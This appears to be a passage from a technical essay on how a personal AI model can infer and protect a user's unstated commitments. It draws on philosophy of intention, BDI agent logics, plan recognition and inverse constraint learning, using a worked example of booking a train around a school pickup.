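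PExA's calendar worked differently, treating scheduling requirements as soft constraints that it could relax with a penalty. When no schedule met every requirement, it offered Helen several that each broke some requirement and let her choose. One of the developers' sample screens shows a warning sign on a proposed meeting that overlaps with a coffee appointment. An entry for the school run could therefore have appeared as one more overlap that Ana was free to accept. That may be reasonable when she is looking at the screen, but it doesn't filter out the conflicting option, which stays on the list. It would also give little protection if the system could book by itself.

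PExA also had no means of recognising what the user was doing from her recent actions, although its developers wanted to add one. It would have had no record of an unwritten promise that Ana had made to Ben over lunch. There is also little evidence that PExA worked. In 2007 it still ran in a partly simulated office, where it could send real e-mails but only simulate purchases, and the developers had done only informal user studies of some of its parts.

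PExA already reminded users of deadlines and warned them about problems. In *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler* (2009), Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues developed this kind of help, which falls under the second demand, advancing the user's plans. They added a layer to the agent that looks for actions that might help the user and decides when performing them would be appropriate. A longer account, *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (2012), turned the idea into an operational framework.

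The butler's separate layer fits the distinction between the two demands well, because a designer can add or remove it without changing the rest of the agent. But the design is for task management, so the butler could probably advance only the plans that the task manager already tracked. An agent like this might remind Ana to prepare her slides for the client but have no information about her daughter.

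*A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (2026) also treats the user and the assistant as two separate agents, but describes them using decision theory. It models assistance as an optimisation problem in which the two make a series of decisions under uncertainty, and uses the model to define terms such as delegation. In such a problem, Ana's promise to Ben affects the result only if someone has included it as a constraint or given it a value, so the designer still has to find out that she made it.

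### How an assistant differs from a partner

Kate and Dan agreed to cook together. Ana only asked for a booking, which in Grosz and Kraus's terms is closer to contracting out a job. If Kate and Dan are renovating their house and hire someone to redo the floors, they intend that this person be able to do the work, but the contractor doesn't have to intend that the renovation succeed. A contractor with no such intention could sell Ana a seat on the 18:00 train, as a ticket machine would.

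The filter therefore requires more of an assistant than contracting does, but less than a shared plan does. The assistant has to intend that Ana be able to keep her commitments, but Ana doesn't have to agree to a joint plan or form any intentions about the assistant's other work.

Without an agreement, though, Ana also doesn't know her assistant's intentions the way partners know each other's. SharedPlans require the members of a group to believe that they are all committed to one another's parts, and that the others believe this too. If Ana doesn't know that her assistant is allowing for the school run, she will check the arrival time herself, and if she wrongly assumes that it is, nobody will check. An assistant could avoid much of this trouble by listing, with each booking, the commitments it took into account.

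Incomplete knowledge is a more serious problem. The axiom covers only the conflicts that an agent believes exist. Grosz and Kraus point out that if Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she can plan to use them all in her mushroom puffs without breaking any rule. To catch every conflict, partners would have to work out all the ways the others might do their parts, or keep one another fully informed all the time. Grosz and Kraus consider both impractical, and the first would also rule out most of what anyone might want to do.

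Kate at least knows that Dan is making lasagna, whereas Ana's assistant may not know that there is a school run at all. Taken literally, the axiom would let an assistant that never opened her calendar book whatever it liked, because it would know of no conflicts. The helping axioms give it a reason to look, since an assistant that intends that Ana's plans succeed, and isn't sure that they will, can help by finding out what they are. So although an assistant can avoid obstructing a plan without advancing it, it has to make some effort on Ana's behalf before the filter is very useful. Grosz and Kraus leave the amount of effort to the designer and expect it to grow with the harm an unforeseen conflict would cause, which in the case of a child left waiting outside a school is enough to justify at least checking the calendar.

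The axiom also doesn't specify which of two conflicting intentions the agent should give up. When Kate sees that spinach squares would take Dan's pan, she can drop them or talk him into making spaghetti. Ana's assistant could make its intentions consistent, and so satisfy the axiom, by booking the 18:00 train and giving up its intention that she be able to collect her daughter.

Intentions are normally stable, which makes this less likely in a single person, but an assistant needs a stricter rule because the school run isn't its plan to revise. Grosz and Kraus allow agents to drop an intention for various reasons, including a shortage of resources, and don't always require them to tell their partners. They contrast this with an earlier model by Cohen, Levesque and Nunes, in which agents keep a joint goal until they believe that they have achieved it or that it is impossible. They can also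 drop the goal if they come to believe that a condition the commitment depends on is false. An agent that privately learns that the goal has been achieved or has become impossible must tell the others.

Grosz and Kraus see their model's flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is for partners of equal standing, but the older, more rigid rule suits an assistant better. The assistant's designer could make each protective intention depend on Ana still having the commitment. If she arranged for a neighbour to collect her daughter, the assistant could stop protecting 17:30, but it couldn't stop just because it found a cheap fare. If it found that no train could get her back in time, it would have to tell her instead of quietly choosing the least bad train.

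The assistant may still be wrong about Ana's commitments. Perhaps her partner collects their daughter on Thursdays, and the calendar is out of date. An assistant that only filters would then needlessly rule out a cheaper train, costing her €25. One that also tries to advance the plan might hire a babysitter or write to the school, and Ana would have to pay the babysitter or explain the message. So when a principal has never discussed her plans with the assistant, it has better reason to avoid obstructing them than to act on them unasked.

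## Which budgets, schedules and loyalties count as commitments

An assistant protecting Ana's commitments has to distinguish them from everything else it knows about her. Her calendar, messages and receipts also show what she likes, what she usually does and what she expects to happen on Thursday. If the assistant treated all of this as binding, it would rule out almost every train.

### A test based on what intentions do

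The test can start from the three roles that Bratman gives intentions: they raise the question of how to achieve them, rule out conflicting intentions and guide action when the time comes. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned these roles into a formal theory for artificial agents. The theory also requires agents to track whether their attempts succeed and to be inclined to try again if they fail, according to *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 overview.

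An assistant can turn the roles into three questions about anything it believes Ana might be committed to:

1. Does she look for ways to bring it about, or would she if she had none?
2. Does she turn down options because they would prevent it?
3. If her first attempt failed, would she try another way?

For the school run, the answer to all three questions is yes. If the metro stopped running, Ana would take a taxi. She may also look for a window seat, but she wouldn't refuse a train because it had only aisle seats left.

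Habits are harder to tell apart from commitments, because a habit can shape what someone does as regularly as an intention. Ana may buy coffee at the station before every trip, but if the queue is long she boards without it and doesn't think about it again. How often she does something is therefore weak evidence of a commitment. An assistant can learn more from what she does when something gets in the way, although it will see that less often.

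Cheng (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for such evidence in navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. Across four experiments, human players did three things that an agent driven purely by desire did not. They kept heading for their original destination after an unexpected drift had made it the worse choice. They avoided paths that could lead to many futures, which bound them to the one they had picked. They committed to a distant future before they had reached the nearer one. The destinations were equally desirable, so a preference between them can't explain this behaviour. But the games did not compare commitments with habits, so they don't help us tell whether Ana's coffee is a commitment or a habit.

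### Effects that a person expects but does not intend

Ana also expects things to happen on Thursday that she has never decided on. Bratman's case of two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length, shows why these are not commitments. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children, terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and he knows the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about this but concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Both men expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends it.

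Some moral philosophers give this difference great weight. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, knowingly causing a harm in pursuit of a good end can be permissible even when using the same harm as a means would be wrong. Bratman is mainly interested in the psychological difference, which shows in the three roles of intention. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they are in class. Suppose each man considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would defeat his plan, but Strategic Bomber can welcome it. If the children survived, only Terror Bomber would have a reason to try again.

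In his 1987 book, Bratman argues that a person can choose a package of consequences without intending each part of it. Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths when he compared packages, and he chose one that included them. But that choice gives him no reason to make sure that the children die, so Bratman's claim seems right if an intention is whatever plays the three roles.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, describes someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that such an action is intentional when described as reaching for the book and unintentional when described as knocking over the coffee. Bridewell adds that if it happened every time, we might suspect the person of using the book as an excuse. An assistant could mistakenly form a similar suspicion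 about Ana if client meetings had made her miss her last six concerts, because her calendar would look much like that of someone who avoids concerts.

### Side effects in formal theories

Formal theories have had trouble leaving side effects out. Cohen and Levesque build commitment from what they call a persistent goal. In simplified notation, an agent x has a persistent goal that p if

Goal(x, later p) and Bel(x, not p), and x keeps the goal until Bel(x, p) or Bel(x, never p)

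Here Bel stands for belief. As with the joint goals described earlier, the agent can drop the goal once it seems achieved or impossible.

In this logic, an ordinary goal is anything that holds in all the futures the agent has chosen, and the agent chooses only among futures it believes possible. Suppose Ana would like to hear a concert in Paris at 15:00 on Thursday but is certain that going to Lyon means missing it. She misses the concert in every future she has chosen, so missing it counts as one of her goals. But it need not be a persistent goal. If the organisers moved the concert to the evening, she would stop believing that the trip ruled it out, and she could drop the goal of missing the concert while keeping the goal of going to Lyon.

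In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) revise the theory and concede that it gets this result "for the wrong reasons". The weakness is probably that the result depends on something changing. If Ana never doubted that the trip meant missing the concert, and the trip went ahead, the two goals could last equally long. The definition could then count her as committed to missing the concert, even though she would have been glad to attend.

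Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, avoid the problem in a different way. Their example is a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always brings pain. In their model, each world the patient believes possible must contain a matching goal world, but she can also have goal worlds that match nothing she believes possible. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. A goal has to hold in all of her goal worlds, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. A similar step takes her from goals to intentions. Unlike the persistent goal, this method works however firm her belief is. But it only allows an agent not to intend a side effect. The designer still has to decide which effects Ana intends, and the three questions are more useful for that.

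She isn't looking for ways to miss the concert, and she wouldn't reject a train because it let her attend. If the client ended the meeting at noon, a 12:30 train would get her back to Paris at about 14:30, in time for the concert and then the school run. An assistant that had recorded missing the concert as part of her plan would block this train, although it clashes with nothing she has decided. Attending the concert isn't a commitment either, so the assistant doesn't have to protect it, but it is a reason to prefer the earlier train over others that pass the filter.

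### Budgets

A budget limits a resource that many choices draw on, so a purchase may break it only in combination with others. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, give the example of Bobby, a household robot that wants to buy food in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon but has enough money for only one of them. Writing ◇ for "it is possible that", Bobby's beliefs are:

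◇(food) and ◇(equipment) and not ◇(food and equipment)

A robot that checked the purchases one at a time would approve both. Van Zee and colleagues therefore attach preconditions to whole sequences of actions as well as to single actions. Ana's assistant likewise has to consider the price of a ticket together with everything else she must pay for out of her €180. It does this as part of the compatibility check.

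An assistant that sees only Ana's figure of €180 can't tell how firm the limit is. If she has no more money, the limit is a fact about what she can afford, and a more expensive trip is impossible whatever she intends. If she decided to spend no more than that on travel this month, it is a commitment she can revise. If her employer set the limit, it binds her even if she thinks it foolish.

A spending limit that Ana set for herself passes the test, because she looks for cheaper fares and turns down expensive ones to stay within it. It fits less neatly into Cohen and Levesque's theory, where a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. Ana is already within her budget and only wants to stay there. A designer could solve this by defining the goal as being within budget at the end of the month, which hasn't happened yet.

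Van Zee and colleagues also show how an agent can make its plans fit a budget in a way that nobody wants. Bobby could consistently intend to buy both the food and the equipment if he could rob a bank in between. If that were the only way to buy both, the two intentions would imply the robbery. Ana's assistant might do something milder, such as keeping her travel budget intact by paying for her ticket from an account she keeps for her daughter. It helps to record which money a limit covers and what the rest is for.

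Some limits follow from a plan without being commitments themselves. Bridewell mentions that someone who intends to walk to the bakery can buy only what is comfortable to carry. If a friend offers a lift, the limit disappears, and the shopper can buy more without breaking a commitment. The limit resembles Ana's missed concert because the shopper only expects it to hold while the plan stays the same.

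### Schedules

A schedule fixes times and places. Van Zee and colleagues call this "commitment toward time" and represent an intention as an action paired with a time. They show why it is needed with three versions of an agent called Bobby. The first drops its current task whenever someone makes a new request, so it finishes nothing. The second puts every task off until the last moment and reaches the grocery store just after it closes. The third agrees to shop at 14:00 and cook at 18:00. At noon, when it is free, it accepts a three-hour cleaning job, which overlaps with the shopping, so there is no dinner.

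A calendar mixes commitments with other information. An entry for the concert may only be a reminder that it is on, and the school's closing time is a fact that Ana didn't decide and can't change. An accepted invitation, a paid ticket or a message telling someone when to expect her is better evidence of a commitment. Some commitments leave the hour open. If Ana has decided to ring her mother on Thursday and an assistant blocks out 14:00 because she usually rings then, it has added a time she didn't commit to.

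Other plans are commitments to keep a choice open. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, considers a traveller who will go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria on the same dates. The traveller expects to learn later which is better, and isn't indifferent between them as someone offered two cookies might be. Until then the traveller intends to keep both possible, even if this means preparing for both. Ferrero argues that this is a full intention, as stable as any other, although it will eventually lead to only one trip.

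Suppose Ana holds refundable tickets for trains home at 14:00 and 15:00 because she doesn't know when the meeting will end. She is committed to keeping both tickets until she makes up her mind or has to choose, but she isn't committed to either train. An assistant that cancelled one ticket to tidy up her bookings would defeat her plan to decide on the day.

### Standing policies

In *Intention and Personal Policies* (1989), Bratman extended his theory to intentions about types of occasion. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt doesn't decide afresh on every drive. When she sees that she is about to drive, the policy leads her to intend to buckle up. She can also make an exception in an emergency without giving up the policy. Bratman distinguishes blocking a policy in one case from reconsidering the policy, and an assistant should too. Suppose Ana has a rule against taking the last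 train of the day, because a cancellation would leave her stranded. She might still take that train once when a friend in Lyon has offered her a spare room, and the assistant would be wrong to conclude that she had dropped the rule.

Psychologists have studied small plans of a similar form. Bridewell describes Peter Gollwitzer's "implementation intentions", such as a dieter's plan to skip dessert when ordering dinner at a restaurant. Even if the dieter forgets the plan during the day, opening the menu may bring it back. An assistant can easily store a rule like this because the rule includes its own trigger. Exceptions are harder to store. Ferrero holds that most intentions are implicitly conditional, so a person who says she intends to do something usually means she will do it if certain unspoken conditions hold. An assistant that stores Ana's policy exactly as she worded it will therefore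 sometimes apply it where she wouldn't.

A policy and a habit can produce the same booking record. If Ana has come home from Lyon in the evening on her last ten trips, she may want to avoid the afternoon crowds, or her meetings may have ended late. One message in which she turned down a convenient afternoon train would be better evidence of a policy than the ten bookings.

### Promises

A promise can bind Ana even if it plays none of the three roles in her thinking. If she forgot she had promised to take Ben's train, she wouldn't look up its departure time or turn down other trains, but she would still wrong him by travelling separately. So something also counts as a commitment if the principal owes it to another person.

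Philosophers disagree about where such a claim comes from. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases it on assurance. Roughly, if Ana deliberately leads Ben to expect her company, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, she must travel with him unless he agrees otherwise or she has a special justification. David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), argues that a promise gives the other person authority over the matter, whatever that person expects.

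The two accounts give different results if Ben hears a false rumour that Ana is driving to Lyon and stops expecting her. Scanlon's principle then has less assurance to protect, but on Owens's account Ben's authority is unchanged. The assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute. On both accounts, Ben can release Ana from the promise, but she can't release herself if she finds a cheaper train.

Cohen and Levesque offer what they call a preliminary account of commitments between people, in which one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another's. Ana's intention to take Ben's train would then depend on her belief that Ben intends to take it. This explains why she is free to travel as she likes if Ben cancels his trip. It doesn't explain why she needs his consent to change her plans if he is still going, so an assistant also has to record whom she promised.

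The assistant should also record the purpose of a commitment, if known. Creel and colleagues argue that agents intend an action to bring about some result. In their example, a lumberjack who strikes a tree twice intends a deeper cut the second time. If Ana and Ben meant to finish their slides on the way, a seat at the other end of Ben's train would satisfy the wording of the promise but defeat its purpose. If Ben were happy to switch trains, another departure with two seats together would serve them just as well.

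### Loyalty

Ana may also be loyal to Ben in ways that no promise covers, and it is less clear that loyalty is an intention. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), Josiah Royce defined it as a person's willing, practical and thoroughgoing devotion to a cause. This is close to a lasting intention, since the person willingly takes up the cause and acts on it. Simon Keller, in *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), describes loyalty as taking something's side because of one's special relationship to it. A person can be on a friend's side without having decided to be, so on this view loyalty need not be an intention. John Kleinig describes loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment one values for its own sake. This includes a commitment, which may require sacrifice, to secure the other's interests or at least not to jeopardise them.

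Loyalty functions only partly like an intention. Ana's loyalty to Ben doesn't give her a definite problem to solve on Thursday or determine which train she takes, but it would stop her from letting the client blame him for a mistake she made. An assistant could reasonably treat loyalty as a source of more specific promises and policies, and let the loyalty itself rule out only options that plainly work against the other person. It would leave smaller matters, such as whether to buy Ben a coffee, to deliberation.

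An assistant can also misread loyalties from spending. The economist Amartya Sen used the word "commitment" for cases in which someone chooses an option she believes is worse for her than another available option. If Ana regularly pays more to travel with Ben, an assistant that treats purchases as a record of her tastes will conclude that she likes expensive trains. A railway's loyalty card can cause the opposite mistake. If Ana uses it only for the discount and would switch to a cheaper operator tomorrow, she has a preference rather than a commitment.

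### When commitments conflict

Sometimes no option satisfies every commitment. Suppose the fare on Ben's train goes up, so that travelling with him would bring the trip's cost to €195. Ana could then no longer keep both her promise and her €180 limit.

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues presented in 2001, deals with such conflicts by ranking rules. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each of these components contains if-then rules. The agent applies the rules in order of priority and skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts one it has already accepted. After accepting a conclusion, it goes back to its belief rules to see what follows.

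Ana's obligations include taking Ben's train, and her intentions include staying within €180. She believes she can't do both. If her intentions rank above her obligations, she accepts the spending limit first, infers that she can't take Ben's train, and skips the promise. If her obligations rank higher, she accepts Ben's train first, infers that the trip will cost more than €180, and skips the limit. Broersen and colleagues use such orderings to define types of agent. For example, a "social" agent puts its obligations before its desires, and a "selfish" one does the reverse.

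An assistant should separate obligations from intentions, because a promise that Ana has forgotten is still an obligation even though it is no longer one of her intentions. But always ranking one kind above the other is too crude. Ana would probably exceed her own limit by €15 to keep a promise, but she might ask Ben to excuse her if his train cost €300 more. BOID can also rank individual rules, so a designer could place one promise above the budget and another below it. Ana should supply the ranking for her own commitments.

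Until she has done so, the assistant can work out who could remove each obstacle. Ana can raise the budget because she set it herself, but only Ben can excuse her from his train. So it makes sense to ask her about the budget first, although this doesn't mean the budget matters less. She can't cancel the school run, but she could have someone else do it.

The table gives default assumptions for each kind of commitment, but evidence about a particular commitment should replace them. Tolerance is how far an option can depart from a commitment before the two conflict.

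| Kind | Typical evidence | What clashes with it | Tolerance | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | A stated limit, an employer's expense rules | Spending that exceeds the limit together with other planned costs, or that uses money meant for something else | Perhaps a few euros if the principal set the limit, none if the money isn't there | Whoever set the limit |
| Schedule | An accepted invitation, a paid ticket, a message saying when to expect her | Anything that puts her in the wrong place or leaves too little time to get there | Often one-sided: she can be early but not late | The principal for her own plans, the others involved for shared ones |
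| Standing policy | A general instruction, a refusal of a convenient option | An option of the type that the policy covers | Exceptions, often unstated | The principal |
| Promise | A message in which she gave her word | Failing to do what she promised, or doing it in a way that defeats its purpose | Depends on what the other person wanted it for | The person to whom she made it |
| Loyalty | Repeated choices that cost her something, the way she talks about someone | Working against that person or group | Wide, except for betrayal | Nobody outright, though the other person may excuse a particular act |

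## Inferring commitments the principal has not stated

Ana didn't mention the school run, so her assistant has to infer it from whatever it can see of her life, such as her messages, calendar, receipts and perhaps her phone's location history. From strongest to weakest, it might find five kinds of evidence:

1. Explicit statements. In September, Ana told a colleague in a message that she has to be at the school by 17:30 on Thursdays.
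2. Calendar entries and bookings. Her calendar has a weekly entry for the school, or she has paid for an after-school club that closes at 17:30.
3. Past refusals. She turned down a Thursday meeting at 17:00 without giving a reason.
4. Regularities in behaviour. She was home in time for a 17:30 pick-up on each of the last eight Thursdays.
5. What people in her position usually owe. She has a young child, and parents of young children often have to collect them from school.

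This order is only a default, since a booking Ana made yesterday may be better evidence than a message she wrote a year ago. Facts about parents in general come last because they don't include the day or time of the pickup, and Ana's partner may be the one doing it.

The assistant can take an explicit statement more or less at face value after checking that it is still current. To use the other evidence, it needs a model of how Ana's commitments lead to what it observes.

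### Working back from an action to a plan

Plan recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from some of their actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which the observer starts with a description of the possible actions and their effects, the initial situation, a list of candidate goals, and an ordered but incomplete record of what the person did. The observer then ranks the goals or assigns a probability to each.

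Ramírez and Geffner showed in 2009 that an ordinary planning program can infer someone's goal from their actions by solving two planning problems for each possible goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a version in which the program finds the best plan for the goal and the best plan that also includes the observed actions. If the second plan is nearly as good as the first, the observed actions were an efficient way to pursue that goal.

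Suppose Ana leaves her office at 16:45 on a Thursday and takes the metro north. That line is on the quickest route to the school, which takes 40 minutes. Going home that way takes 45 minutes, compared with 40 by the quickest route, and going to her gym takes 55 minutes, compared with 25. The assistant can nearly rule out the gym, but a five-minute difference is too small to tell whether she is going to the school or home.

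Solving two planning problems for every goal is slow. Pereira and colleagues developed a faster method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include:

score(goal) = landmarks observed so far / all landmarks of the goal

If Ana is collecting her daughter, the plan might have three landmarks: leaving the office, reaching the school and signing the register. If she is going to a parents' evening, it might have four: booking a slot, leaving the office, reaching the school and seeing the teacher. If the assistant knows only that Ana left the office and reached the school, collecting her daughter scores 2/3 and the parents' evening scores 2/4. If it then finds a booked slot, the parents' evening rises to 3/4 and scores higher.

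Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models can also infer goals from actions without special training. On puzzles from four standard planning domains, they measured how often the true goal was among a method's top-ranked answers. The landmark method improved from 45% when given a tenth of the actions to 99% when given all of them. GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%, but GPT-4o only went from 44% to 45%, and did worse in between. GPT-OSS-20B went from 67% to 97%, though its early score was high partly because it named about five goals per puzzle. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these numbers may understate what current assistants can do. But any assistant is worth testing for GPT-4o's failure to improve with more evidence, because a model that relies on its initial guess about what parents do at 16:45 would miss the booked slot.

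Plan recognition can only choose from a list of candidate goals, so someone or something has to add the school run to that list first. It also doesn't identify what Ana would refuse to give up for that goal. Even certainty that she is on her way to the school doesn't establish whether she would have let a neighbour go instead.

### A tempting path never taken

Refusals are better evidence of what someone won't do, but people rarely announce them. An assistant can still infer one if it knows which options a person had and how attractive they were. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. They assume that the observer already knows what the person is trying to maximise, and then look for the prohibitions that best explain the paths the person took. For a set of constraints C, the probability of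 a path is

P(path | C) = exp(βR(path)) / Z(C) if C allows the path, and 0 otherwise

R is the path's reward, for example a low fare or a short journey. β measures how closely the person sticks to the best path. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person always picks the best path. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all paths that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

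Adding a constraint removes paths from this sum, so Z(C) shrinks and every remaining path becomes more probable. If the person only ever took remaining paths, the constraint makes their behaviour easier to explain. Let p be the probability that an unconstrained person would take one of the forbidden paths. Over N independent journeys that all avoid those paths, the constraint makes the observed behaviour more probable by a factor of

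(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

The factor is large only if p is large, that is, if the forbidden paths were tempting.

Suppose Ana has made four earlier Thursday trips to Lyon, each time with four trains home to choose from. The trains that reach Paris at 16:00 and 17:00 each have a value (βR) of 1. The 18:00 arrival is cheaper and has a value of 2, and the midnight arrival has a value of −2. Without a constraint, she would take the 18:00 arrival 57% of the time and the midnight one about 1% of the time. She has never taken either. Her four choices are about 29 times as probable if she has a rule against arriving at 18:00 than if she had no rule, but only 1.04 times as probable if her rule is against arriving at midnight, because she would almost certainly have avoided that train anyway.

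Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect in a simulation. Agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. Their method didn't find this rule, because agents heading right would hardly ever have made that move even without it.

A rule against everything Ana hasn't done would always fit her behaviour best, so the method also needs a way to stop adding constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next improves the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the size of the constraint set, which serves the same purpose. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, Scobee and Sastry's method could match the data very closely even when many of the constraints it found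 were false, so four trips to Lyon are very few to infer constraints from.

They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first recorded the same task without the obstacle to learn how people normally walk. The method detected the obstacle, though it missed parts of it and marked three other squares as forbidden. Ana's assistant could look for a similar baseline in the school holidays. If she often takes the later train in August but never in term time, a school duty is a much more likely explanation than a dislike of late trains.

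Without such a baseline, the assistant can easily mistake a preference for a constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so methods of this kind generally assume that the rewards are known. If the assistant overestimates how much Ana cares about fares, she will seem to be following a rule whenever she takes an early train over a cheaper one. She may also not have known about the cheaper train. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes more generally that a few actions often fit several explanations once an observer allows for false beliefs and biases.

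The method also can't handle exceptions. A single journey that breaks a constraint rules out that constraint, because the formula gives such a journey a probability of zero. If a neighbour collected Ana's daughter once and Ana came home at 18:00, the assistant would conclude that there was no rule. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing the requirement that every journey comply in future work, and an assistant would need to do so because most of a person's commitments have exceptions.

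More recent research makes better use of the missing paths. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model of how a system behaves to generate paths close to the expert's that would have earned more. Because the expert didn't take these better paths, the method treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids, and nobody has to break the constraint to find out where it lies. The method also uses a condition that holds at any constrained optimum:

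λ · c(path) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and c(path) ≤ 0

Here c(path) is zero when the path is exactly at the limit and negative when it is within the limit, and λ measures how strongly the limit affects the person's choice. At least one of the two must be zero, so a limit that affects the choice is one the path has reached exactly. If later trains are cheaper and Ana always takes the last one that reaches Paris by 17:00, the assistant can infer that she has a limit and that it probably falls between 17:00 and the next arrival at 18:00. But Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with expert demonstrations, and Ana's choices of train are much further from optimal.

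*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) goes further, with a method for choosing where each new demonstration should start and end to reduce uncertainty about the constraint as much as possible. An assistant can't send Ana to Lyon as an experiment, but it can search her records for days when a good late option was available and give less attention to the many days when there wasn't one.

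### What past effort leaves behind

Sometimes the assistant has no record of Ana's choices and sees only their result. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the result can be enough, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. The robot can therefore infer that it should go around the vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot sees an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that it shouldn't walk on the carpet.

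Let θ be a set of weights that describes how much Alice cares about different features of the room, such as broken vases. The method looks for the weights that make the present state most probable:

P(present state | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in that state

Ana's calendar might contain evidence of a commitment she hasn't stated. Suppose her afternoons are full of meetings except on Thursdays, when she has nothing after 15:00. If colleagues send her invitations for every day of the week, the gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The assistant can infer that she has probably been declining or moving meetings to keep that time free, even if it hasn't seen her do so.

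Not everything in the present state is worth preserving. Shah and colleagues' room contained a toy train that moved along a track by itself. Their method gave no weight to the train's position, since Alice's wishes didn't help to explain it. A simpler method, which penalised any change from the initial state, made the robot break the train to keep it in place. An assistant that tried to keep Ana's calendar exactly as it found it would make a similar mistake, because other people added many of the entries.

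An intact vase is also weak evidence that Alice wants it intact if she had no reason to go near it. In one test, the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's, and the robot broke it. When the researchers treated Alice's starting point as unknown, the method included histories in which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. Similarly, an empty Sunday in Ana's calendar is weak evidence that she keeps Sundays free if nobody invites her to meetings on Sundays.

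The method's results also depend on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. Assuming too short a time revealed little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. Assuming too long a time did less harm to inferences about what to avoid, but it made inferences about tasks worse. For example, two apples in a basket after an assumed 100 steps would imply that Alice can't want apples very much. A Thursday afternoon that has stayed free through a year of invitations is better evidence of a commitment than one that has stayed free for two weeks, so an assistant should check when Ana started using the calendar.

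Shah and colleagues could consider every possible history only because their rooms were small grids. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained models to simulate backwards from the present state, so they could apply the idea to simulated robots with continuous movement. In some cases, a single snapshot of a robot balancing was enough to reproduce the skill. They also point out a limit that more computing wouldn't remove: Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, not because he likes it that way. Likewise, 40 unread messages from the school don't show that Ana is indifferent to it.

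A further difficulty is that a principal might have accepted arrangements other than the current one. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a household robot puts away new objects according to a user's preferences, which it infers from how the room looks now and, if available, from earlier arrangements. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) likewise uses a partly arranged room and examples of the same user's earlier arrangements. According to the 2025 paper, the task is especially hard when a user would accept several places for the same object. Similarly, much of what is on a calendar could have gone at another time. Ana may have her dentist's appointment on a Tuesday only because the dentist offered her that day.

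Shah and colleagues' method produces a set of weights, which they add to the reward for the robot's task. A large enough reward for reaching the door could therefore outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase, just as a low enough fare could outweigh the school run. An assistant might infer from the state of the world that Ana protects her Thursdays, but that doesn't establish that the protected time should rule out a booking.

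### Eight punctual Thursdays

Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana has a fixed duty at 17:30 on Thursdays. It then finds that she was home in time on all of the last eight. It estimates that she would be home in time on 95% of Thursdays if she had the duty, allowing for late trains and the occasional favour from a neighbour, and on 60% if she didn't. If the weeks are independent, Bayes' rule gives

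P(duty | 8 of 8) = 0.2 × 0.95⁸ / (0.2 × 0.95⁸ + 0.8 × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.133 / (0.133 + 0.013) ≈ 0.91

One punctual Thursday favours the duty by only about 1.6 to 1 (0.95/0.6). Multiplying the ratios for eight such Thursdays gives almost 40 to 1.

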